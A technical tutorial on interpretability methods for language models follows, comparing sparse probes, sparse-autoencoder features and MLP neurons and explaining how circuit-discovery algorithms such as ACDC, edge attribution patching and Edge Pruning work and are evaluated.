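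The circuits for verbs and for reflexive pronouns shared few neurons, although both track the number of a noun and sit in the same block. It would be useful to test whether ablating one leaves the other kind of agreement intact. If it does, the model has two mechanisms. Otherwise, the neurons probably serve several functions and the small overlap is misleading. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of an ablation assumes the circuit computes only the hypothesised variable, which is unlikely to be entirely true of polysemantic neurons. The L0 penalty should reduce the number of unrelated functions that an ablation removes, but it can't separate two functions within one neuron.

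In GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, the search found a circuit for reflexive pronouns in the attention block of layer 7 but none for subject-verb agreement. Ablating the candidate agreement circuits produced only small drops, the clearest in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. If so, a search confined to one block would never find a circuit whose removal matters much. Ablating the circuits in both layers together could test this. They conclude that circuit probing can provide evidence that a real model performs a computation but can't yet show that it doesn't.

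They checked whether the loss function alone explains the method's success. A linear probe trained with the same loss to cluster vectors by label, but without a mask, performed poorly on the arithmetic tasks. They also compared the method with ordinary probes, erasure, counterfactual edits designed to fool a probe, and causal abstraction. They didn't run ACDC or any other automatic circuit search, so it is unclear whether a method with no hypothesis about number would have found the same neurons in layer 6.

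## Should the probe read neurons or learned features?

A sparse probe finds a short list of components only if the concept is concentrated in a few of the units the probe reads. Suppose a concept raises the activation of each of 100 neurons by 0.3, while each neuron also varies independently for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. On a balanced dataset, the best probe on one neuron is right about 56% of the time, a probe on ten about 68%, and a probe on all 100 about 93%, so the concept looks diffuse when the probe reads neurons.

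The concept is still simple in another sense. If we treat the 100 activations as a point in a 100-dimensional space, the concept always moves the point in the same direction, the one in which all the activations rise together. A unit that measured position along that direction would let a 1-sparse probe reach 93%. Researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope of finding such units, but they may not need to, depending on which part of the model they are reading.

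### Why MLP neurons have preferred axes

Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP neurons because a rotation of the residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, gives essentially the same model. To see why, let $h$ be a vector in the residual stream and $W$ a matrix through which the next layer reads it. If we rotate the vector with a matrix $Q$ and compensate in the weights, the layer receives exactly what it did before:

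$$(hQ)(Q^{\top}W)=h\,(QQ^{\top})\,W=hW.$$

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives this derivation and identifies the normalisation step before each layer as the only obstacle. RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, avoids this obstacle because it divides a vector by a multiple of its length, and rotation doesn't change length. *ARO* (2026) explains that the whole model then computes exactly the same function if the same rotation is applied to the word vectors, every layer and the output matrix.

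*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that preferred axes still emerge in the residual stream in practice, and attributes them to Adam, a standard training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes. But this dependence gives no particular reason to expect the preferred axes to match concepts.

The argument for rotation fails inside the MLP. Take a layer with two neurons and the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The results differ, so rotating the surrounding weights can't compensate for the change. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), this makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own, though superposition can still make them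 polysemantic.

Only the activations just after the nonlinear function have this advantage. The MLP then multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary again. Some studies use "neuron" for an entry of either the activation vector or the output vector, so a finding about "neurons" may concern entries that lack the advantage.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

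A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

$$x=\underbrace{\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b}_{\hat x}+\varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i(x)\ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the reconstruction $\hat x$ misses. In the simplest version, training minimises

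$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second pushes most features to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but usually increases the reconstruction error. The dictionary has many more features than the vector has entries. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many.

This training uses no concept labels. A person or another language model names a feature afterwards by reading the text that activates it. The researcher can then fit a k-sparse probe to the features as she would to neurons.

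### Do learned features make better probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or an athlete plays basketball. They read the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each prompt, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, none of which used SAE features.

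When researchers try many methods on many tasks, a favoured method can easily win some comparisons by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each task and recorded its score on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

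SAE probes brought no average gain when the training set shrank to as few as two examples or when the share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, since a dictionary of ready-made concepts might make up for missing examples. When they flipped up to half the labels, the validation data was unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

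SAE probes also generalised worse to test prompts that differed from the training prompts. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature never fired on the French phrase. The dictionary had learned a feature for the English phrase, so a probe built on it could not recover the broader concept.

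Earlier work reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens.

The features were more helpful for noticing what a probe had learned. A feature for strings of numbers was the best single predictor of whether a headline dated from the Obama administration, with an AUC of 0.782, which suggests a quirk of the dataset. Another, which fired on full stops, distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text because the human examples more often ended in a space. A third fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labelled grammatical. The features mostly saved work here, since Kantamneni and colleagues later found the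 full-stop and labelling problems with logistic regression too, for example by running it over 2.8 million tokens and reading the text it scored highest.

These results are a good reason not to train an SAE just to get a better classifier. They are less informative about sparse probing, because none of the methods compared with the SAE was limited to a few MLP neurons. A researcher who wants a short list of components to ablate needs a comparison that includes that limit.

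### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues made this comparison for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They treated SAE features as nodes in the model's computation and looked for the ones that affect the choice of verb. They also made each error term $\varepsilon$ a node, so the decomposed model still computes exactly what the original does.

For a clean prompt, "The teacher", and a patched one, "The teachers", the measure $m$ is the difference in log-probability between "are" and "is". Activation patching would take a separate run for each node $a$, so attribution patching estimates the effect on $m$ from a gradient:

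$$\text{effect}(a)\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If the gradient is 0.5 and the feature would rise from 0 to 4, the estimate is 2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all nodes. The formula assumes $m$ changes in a straight line, and it underestimated the true effects in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient at ten points between the two values, a slower method called integrated gradients. They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

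In the feature circuits, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. With neurons, explaining just half of the performance took around 1,500 for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. Part of this gap arises because each error node is an entire vector but counts as a single node, which makes the feature circuits look smaller than they are. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged performance, so much of the relevant information was in the part that the SAEs had failed to explain.

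The features did make the mechanism easier to read. Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and others promote singular or plural verbs. Gemma also has features that track whether a noun is singular or plural until the end of its phrase. However, the researchers had kept these circuits small enough to label by hand, and the circuits recovered only about 21% of each model's performance.

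### Using human judgement to remove features

Sparse probing requires a hypothesis before the search. Marks and colleagues developed an editing method, SHIFT, in which a person reads the features after the search and decides which ones ought to matter. They tested it on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so the labels couldn't show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

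The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy.
2. Read text that activates each feature and judge whether the feature is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If the classifier suffers, retrain its final layer on the original biased data with those features still off.

The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit to be irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. They then tested the classifiers on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender. A gender score of 50% means the predictions don't depend on gender.

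| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Neurons removed instead | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, while removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. This is better evidence for the human labels than a survey of how sensible they look, because wrong labels would have led the researchers to remove the wrong features. However, the test covers only one task with a familiar confound, and someone who didn't recognise a feature as related to gender would have left it in.

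For the neuron row, Marks and colleagues selected neurons using the balanced labels, because they found almost none of the neurons readable enough to judge. This still failed, because the neurons most involved in gender also carried information about profession. But Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any entry of a vector in the model, whether or not a nonlinear function had just acted on it.

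### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues argue in their January 2026 paper that this choice made neurons look much worse than they are. They repeated the agreement experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs for each sentence type. Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs with the same performance. Both come from the same MLPs, so one would expect this gap if the nonlinear function gives neurons preferred axes.

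With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, an estimate that needs one backward pass instead of ten. For each prompt, RelP computes gradients as if the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the MLP's nonlinear function were constants, fixed at their values on that prompt. Llama's MLPs also multiply two signals together. If the signals are $a$ and $b$, multiplying each by its gradient credits $ab$ to both, or $2ab$ in total, so RelP halves the gradient there. The approximation only affects the ranking, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

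About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons again came close to SAE features. But these circuits contain only MLP neurons and leave attention running normally, so they don't show how the subject's number gets to the verb's position.

A second task tested whether neurons could also reveal intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected from its label. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting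 a single neuron in layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state.

Picking 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions leaves most of the circuit unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. One neuron in their agreement circuit fires on plural nouns in several languages, but the automatic description of the same activations refers to words for qualities or categories. Another fires positively on the English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A researcher could find such neurons with a probe for grammatical number and still have trouble saying what they compute.

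For MLP layers, the argument for learned features therefore depends more on readability than on sparsity. Crowdworkers rated Marks and colleagues' SAE features as more interpretable than neurons, though again by the broad definition of a neuron. But the researcher has to accept whatever the dictionary leaves in its error term. The dictionary may also split one concept into several narrow features, or a specific feature may replace a general one in cases the general one should cover, a problem called absorption. A different dictionary could give a different list of features from the same model.

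It makes sense to probe MLP activations first, because they need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. The residual stream has no equivalent set of neurons, so the case for learned features is stronger there. When the researcher ablates a learned feature, she should leave the error term in place. Otherwise she will also measure the damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

### Tracing where a probe's direction comes from

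A researcher may also start with an ordinary dense probe and use learned features to find out what it detects. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) do this by making the probe the target of circuit tracing. Most tracing methods explain why a model gave a high logit to some token. But if a model recognises a toxic quotation in a harassment report and continues with a harmless word like "removed", tracing that word doesn't directly explain how the model recognised the toxicity.

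Their probe's direction is the difference between the average residual-stream vectors for positive and negative examples, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, scaled to length one. The quantity to explain is how far a particular prompt's vector $x$ extends in that direction:

$$S(x)=\theta^{\top}x,\qquad \theta=\frac{\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}}{\|\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\|}.$$

They trace the score back through a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the outputs of MLPs from sparse features of their inputs. A feature in one layer can contribute to the outputs of later layers, so a signal that persists doesn't need a new feature at each layer. This produces a graph of the earlier features that raised or lowered $S$ on that prompt.

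Palit and colleagues built two graphs per prompt in Gemma 2 2B, one for the probe and one for the next token, and ablated the features that appeared in only one of them. For toxicity, ablating the probe-only features lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the top token. Ablating the token-only features changed the top token every time and left the average score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe-only features changed the top token in 25% of cases.

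They conclude that the model represents a concept and produces a token through distinct mechanisms. Some separation was likely from the start because they selected each set of features for its effect on one target and excluded features from the other graph. They also don't report ablating random features, so it is unclear how often removing several hundred other features would have changed the token. If removing the probe's features doesn't affect the output, the graph explains why the concept is readable but doesn't show that the model uses it, at least for predicting the next word.

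The graphs are perhaps most useful for criticising the probe. Two first-layer features carried most of the toxicity signal, and they fire on insults about intelligence and on expletives and slurs. The dataset paired toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions on the same topic, so the probe could not rely on topic but could still rely on swear words. One of the main truthfulness features responds to place names, and many of the training statements were about cities. An important sentiment feature appeared for 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews. These findings would give a researcher good reason to narrow her hypothesis or collect better negative examples.

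She would still rely on the transcoder. Palit and colleagues point out that any feature it merges with another or leaves out will be missing from the graph. The probe also has to work. In Llama 3.2 1B, the truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate at the layer they traced, and ablating the roughly 11 features specific to it left the score essentially unchanged.

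## How do ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scores find circuits?

A researcher can also look for a circuit without naming a concept first. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC for this purpose in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and adapted two older methods, subnetwork probing and the Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), to do the same. ACDC removes connections one at a time, subnetwork probing trains a mask over all the components together, and HISP ranks components using a gradient.

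### What the researcher supplies

All three methods need a metric, a graph of the model's components, and matched clean and corrupted prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". For subject-verb agreement, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses as its metric the total probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject, minus the total for verbs that don't.

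The nodes of the graph are usually attention heads and MLPs. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so each node reads the sum of all earlier outputs. The graph therefore has a connection, or edge, from each node to every later one. A head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine where it attends, and the value determines what it copies. Counting the edges into each input separately gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small.

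Removing the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ means giving $v$ the output that $u$ had on the corrupted prompt. Other nodes that read $u$ still receive its current output. If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, the input to $v$ is

$$\sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,z_u+(1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\big),$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ is its output in an unmodified run on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in place, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the model on the corrupted prompt.

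Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, prompts and a metric, then decides how finely to divide the model, and finally patches one part after another to see which can be removed. ACDC automates only the patching. Atkinson, who wrote the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* with Prakash (2024), values ACDC more for showing that this step can be automated and evaluated than for its algorithm.

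The choice of corrupted prompts strongly affects the result. If "keys" is swapped for "key", the search should keep edges that carry grammatical number and remove edges that only signal that a verb is due, since that signal is the same in both runs. The researcher's prompts therefore contain a rough hypothesis about which feature matters, even though she hasn't labelled any.

ACDC missed some components when Conmy and colleagues tested it on models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into small transformers whose correct circuits are known in advance. Those components depend only on the positions of the tokens, which were the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. ACDC found them once the researchers also randomised the position information in the corrupted runs.

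The choice of nodes can also hide the separate jobs a head does. A manual study of a small model that completes Python documentation had found one head doing different jobs at two positions in the text. To save time, Conmy and colleagues treated each head as a single node across all positions, so their graph could not separate the two jobs.

### ACDC line by line

Let $G$ be the full graph, $H$ the subgraph that remains at any point, and $\tau$ a threshold that the researcher chooses. ACDC works as follows:

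1. Set $H$ equal to $G$.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node $v$ and go through the nodes that feed into it.
4. For each such node $w$, temporarily remove the edge from $w$ to $v$ by substituting the corrupted value. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
5. Run $H_{\text{new}}$ on all the prompts and compute the average KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's.
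6. Delete the edge permanently if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

7. Otherwise put the edge back. Continue until every edge has had its test, then return $H$.

ACDC removes irrelevant parts of the model by working backwards from the output. Once it has deleted every edge leaving a node, changing that node's inputs can't affect the output. Removing the edges into that node then doesn't increase the KL divergence, so ACDC deletes them too.

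Suppose $\tau=0.01$ and ACDC reaches three ordinary edges, then two that back each other up. Deleting either of those two adds 0.001 while the other remains, but then deleting the other adds 0.5.

| Edge | KL before the test | KL without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edge 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Delete |
| Ordinary edge 2 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.03 | Keep |
| Ordinary edge 3 | 0.002 | 0.402 | 0.4 | Keep |
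| Backup A | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 | Delete |
| Backup B | 0.003 | 0.503 | 0.5 | Keep |

The final subgraph reproduces the model's predictions almost exactly, with a KL divergence of 0.003, but it omits a connection that the model could use as a backup. If ACDC had visited B first, it would have deleted B and kept A. The choice between A and B is as arbitrary as a 1-sparse probe's choice between two duplicate neurons.

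Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. If $x$ and $y$ are the heads' outputs, the MLP computes

$$1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y),$$

which is 1 if at least one head outputs 1, and 0 if both output 0. ACDC kept only one of the two heads.

The order of the search therefore matters. By default, Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers first and, within a layer, went from higher-numbered to lower-numbered heads. The numbering is arbitrary, yet on the induction task they got better results by going through the heads in the opposite order. In induction, a model completes a repeated sequence, such as the second "Dursley" in a sentence.

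The threshold doesn't limit the total error, because ACDC compares each new subgraph with the previous one and small increases accumulate. With $\tau=0.01$, 200 deletions that each add 0.005 to the KL divergence would bring it to 1, even though each increase is below the threshold. It therefore makes sense to check the finished circuit as a whole and to try several thresholds.

Lowering ACDC's threshold can considerably change the circuit it finds. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". With a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with 9 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, all of which an earlier manual study had also identified. With a threshold of 0.00398, it kept 443 edges. This larger circuit included heads that make the right answer less likely, which the smaller circuit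 had missed, but also many heads that the manual study had not found. A researcher can't tell from the threshold alone whether those extra heads are mistakes by ACDC or omissions in the manual study.

### Why KL divergence, and what it costs

Conmy and colleagues generally prefer KL divergence to the logit difference because it applies to any next-token prediction without requiring them to choose right and wrong words. It also penalises a circuit that outperforms the full model.

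The search becomes unstable if the goal is instead to make the subgraph match the full model's logit difference. Suppose the model's difference is 3.5 and some edge contributes 1 to it. ACDC deletes the edge if the current subgraph's difference is 4.5, because that gives a perfect match, but keeps it if the subgraph is already at 3.5, because deleting it would create an error of 1. In an early version of the algorithm, the subgraph's difference ranged from 1.5 to 5 within one run, so whether ACDC kept an edge could depend heavily on when it tested that edge.

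ACDC tests each edge once, and every test needs a new run of the model on the prompts. The number of edges, and therefore of tests, grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. An ACDC run on IOI took 8 minutes on one data-centre GPU when Conmy and colleagues didn't split the heads into query, key and value. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

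### From a subgraph to an explanation

Each test in ACDC checks the hypothesis that a particular edge doesn't matter for the task. Conmy and colleagues took the idea from causal scrubbing, which tests more detailed claims about what a component represents. For example, if a head carries only the subject's number, its output on one sentence with a plural subject should be interchangeable with its output on another. ACDC can't test this claim because it always keeps the original values of edges in the circuit and replaces all the others with corrupted values.

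A study by Mathwin and colleagues shows how much work remains after ACDC has found a circuit. They used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Their graph had separate nodes for several positions in the sentence. In the circuit ACDC found, the MLP in layer 7 at the word "is" had more incoming edges than any other node. This is surprising, because "is" contains no information about Dave's gender.

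In the circuit, heads seemed to move information about the name to "is", where later heads pick it up. Mathwin and colleagues then checked that the heads attend to those positions in normal runs, and patched some nodes in between. A useful next test would be a sparse probe for gender on the layer-7 MLP at "is", where few researchers would have thought to look without the search.

### Subnetwork probing without a probe

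In the method that Cao and colleagues introduced, a mask over the model's weights is trained together with a classifier for some linguistic label. Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn it into a circuit finder:

- They removed the classifier, so the masked model makes its usual next-token predictions.
- They replaced the loss on the labels with the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
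- They applied the mask to the outputs of components instead of to weights, and made it interpolate between clean and corrupted outputs.

If $C(x)$ is a component's output on the clean prompt and $C(x')$ its output on the corrupted one, the masked output is

$$Z_C\,C(x)+(1-Z_C)\,C(x').$$

For example, if an output is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a switch set to 0.5 gives 1. A switch between 0 and 1 can therefore produce a value that occurs on neither prompt, but only during training, because the method rounds every switch to 0 or 1 at the end. In the original method, switching off a weight pushed the output towards zero rather than towards its value on the corrupted prompt.

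A penalty with strength $\lambda$ again pushes the mask towards switching components off. As with $\tau$ in ACDC, a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 250.

Gradient descent adjusts all the switches together, so the search doesn't depend on the order in which it visits components. It still tends to miss backup components, because the penalty favours switching off any component whose job another can do. In the toy model with two interchangeable heads, it found only one of them, along with several unnecessary nodes.

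The mask also covers nodes, not edges. If it keeps two nodes, the circuit includes the edge between them even if that edge carries no useful information. Counting edges therefore makes the search look less selective than it was.

Despite its name, this version of subnetwork probing doesn't probe for subject number or any other variable, so it needs no labels. Its performance as a circuit finder is therefore weak evidence of how well Cao and colleagues' original probe works, or how well circuit probing works, since circuit probing trains its mask on a hypothesised variable.

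### Head importance scores

HISP stands for Head Importance Score for Pruning, not "hypothesis-driven sparse probing". It uses neither a hypothesis nor a probe, so its scores are not evidence about sparse probing.

The score comes from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), a study of how many attention heads one can remove from a trained model. Michel and his co-authors multiply the output of each head $h$ by a number $\xi_h$, which is normally 1, and ask how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to it:

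$$s_h(x)=o_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{o_h}\mathcal{L}(x),\qquad I_h=\frac{|s_h(x_1)|+\dots+|s_h(x_n)|}{n}.$$

Here $o_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$, and $s_h(x)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $\xi_h$. The magnitude $|s_h(x)|$ estimates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly. One forward and one backward pass per example give the scores of all the heads.

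The absolute value matters when a head helps on some examples and hurts on others. If $s_h$ is 2 on one example and −2 on another, the plain average is 0, which would make the head look useless, but the average absolute value is 2. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a more recent study of pruning, uses the absolute value for the same reason. The score measures how much a head's output matters but gives little information about what the head does. The same study points out that two heads can get similar scores even though one focuses sharply on a few tokens and the other spreads its attention widely.

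To get a circuit, the researcher keeps the $k$ heads with the highest scores and removes the rest. Conmy and colleagues let $k$ take every possible value, which produces circuits of every size. They also extended the score to any component $C$, replaced the loss with a task metric $F$, and compared clean outputs with corrupted ones instead of with zero:

$$I_C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i)-C(x'_i)\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|.$$

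Suppose a component outputs $(4,1)$ on a clean prompt and $(1,1)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient is $(0.5,2)$. Comparing the clean output with zero gives $4\times0.5+1\times2=4$. Comparing it with the corrupted output gives $3\times0.5+0\times2=1.5$. The second number adds nothing to this result because it is the same on both prompts and so can't encode the feature that distinguishes them.

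Both versions then normalise the scores within each layer, dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares. This can distort comparisons between layers. If one layer has two heads that score 3 and 4, and another has two that score 0.03 and 0.04, both end up with scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and the top-$k$ rule would treat the two layers as equally important.

HISP handles backups even worse than ACDC. In the toy model, both heads output 1 on the clean prompt, so the MLP computes $1-\text{ReLU}(-1)=1$. Slightly reducing either head's output doesn't change the MLP's output, so both gradients are zero, and HISP found neither head.

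### Later methods

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids ACDC's long running time. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies attribution patching, the gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues used on learned features, to every edge, then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is $(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\nabla_v L$, where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. This is essentially the adapted HISP score applied to edges. The estimates are rough, and on the Python task they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects that Syed and colleagues measured by patching each edge. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone. EAP also scores each edge with all the others intact, so it could rate both backups in the example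 above as unimportant and drop both.

A version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, corrects the error that a zero gradient causes. Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over $m$ blends of the clean and corrupted inputs:

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\right),$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the word vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. They use $m=5$. If both heads in the toy model rose steadily from 0 to 1 along this path, the gradient would be 1 at the first two blends and 0 at the other three, so both heads would get a score of 0.4 in size and neither would look useless. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence. Plain EAP can't, because the divergence of the unmodified model from itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient there is zero. Marks and colleagues blended the outputs of nodes instead of the inputs, which Hanna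 and colleagues found slower and about equally good. *EAP-GP* (2025) is a later attempt to reduce the same problem.

Edge Pruning addresses both ACDC's long search time and EAP's failure to account for interactions between edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a switch for every edge to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, with a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a target sparsity. Each switch interpolates between clean and corrupted values, as in the adapted subnetwork probing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) attributes the general advantage of such methods to choosing edges jointly. Edge Pruning needs more memory, however, because each node can receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. Bhaskar and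 colleagues spread this load over several GPUs to search CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 3.88 million edges. They also had to add switches for whole nodes, because it was hard to produce very sparse circuits with edge switches alone.

DiscoGP (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*) learns masks over both weights and edges. A weight mask can separate functions inside a head but leaves the connections between components in place, while an edge mask keeps or removes a head's whole contribution to another node. The loss rewards a circuit that gives the full model's answer, a remainder that performs at chance, and few surviving weights and edges. DiscoGP sets removed parts to zero because patched values can still carry information about the task. On IOI, the clean and corrupted values on an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. This is partly to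 be expected from a well-matched corrupted prompt, but it means that a patched circuit still gets a lot of help from outside. Zeroing removes this help but may push the model into states it never normally enters. Memory use is again a limitation, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* makes it grow more slowly with model size by excluding some connections from the search.

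Multi-granular node pruning, which Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, uses less memory and can also remove individual neurons. It trains switches for whole attention and MLP blocks, heads and neurons in a single run. If a block's switch ends up off, everything inside the block is switched off too. Haider and colleagues report using at least three times less memory than earlier methods, and they searched Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU with 40 gigabytes. Their loss combines KL divergence with a term that encourages the circuit to favour the right answer by a set margin. This could favour a circuit that does the task better than the model, the problem that led Conmy and colleagues to prefer KL divergence alone. The method also has no switches for edges, so it doesn't show which of the surviving components communicate. But it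 returns specific neurons, so a researcher could check whether a sparse probe for the same behaviour selects the same ones.

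## How are faithfulness and completeness measured?

A circuit search always returns something, so researchers need a way to judge the result. The usual criteria come from a manual study of indirect object identification (IOI) that Conmy and colleagues used as a benchmark for ACDC. That study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), explains how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

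They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy that name to the output. Two Negative Name Movers make the right answer less likely. Eight Backup Name Movers do little until the researchers disable the three main Name Movers, and then do most of the copying those heads did.

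### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the same average for the full model. To disable a head, Wang and colleagues replace its output with its average output on prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This average output still carries the information that the sentence contains names, but not that one of them occurs twice.

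Faithfulness compares the full model's score, $F(M)$, with the circuit's score, $F(C)$. The full model scores 3.56. The circuit scores 0.46 lower, so it achieves 87% of the model's performance.

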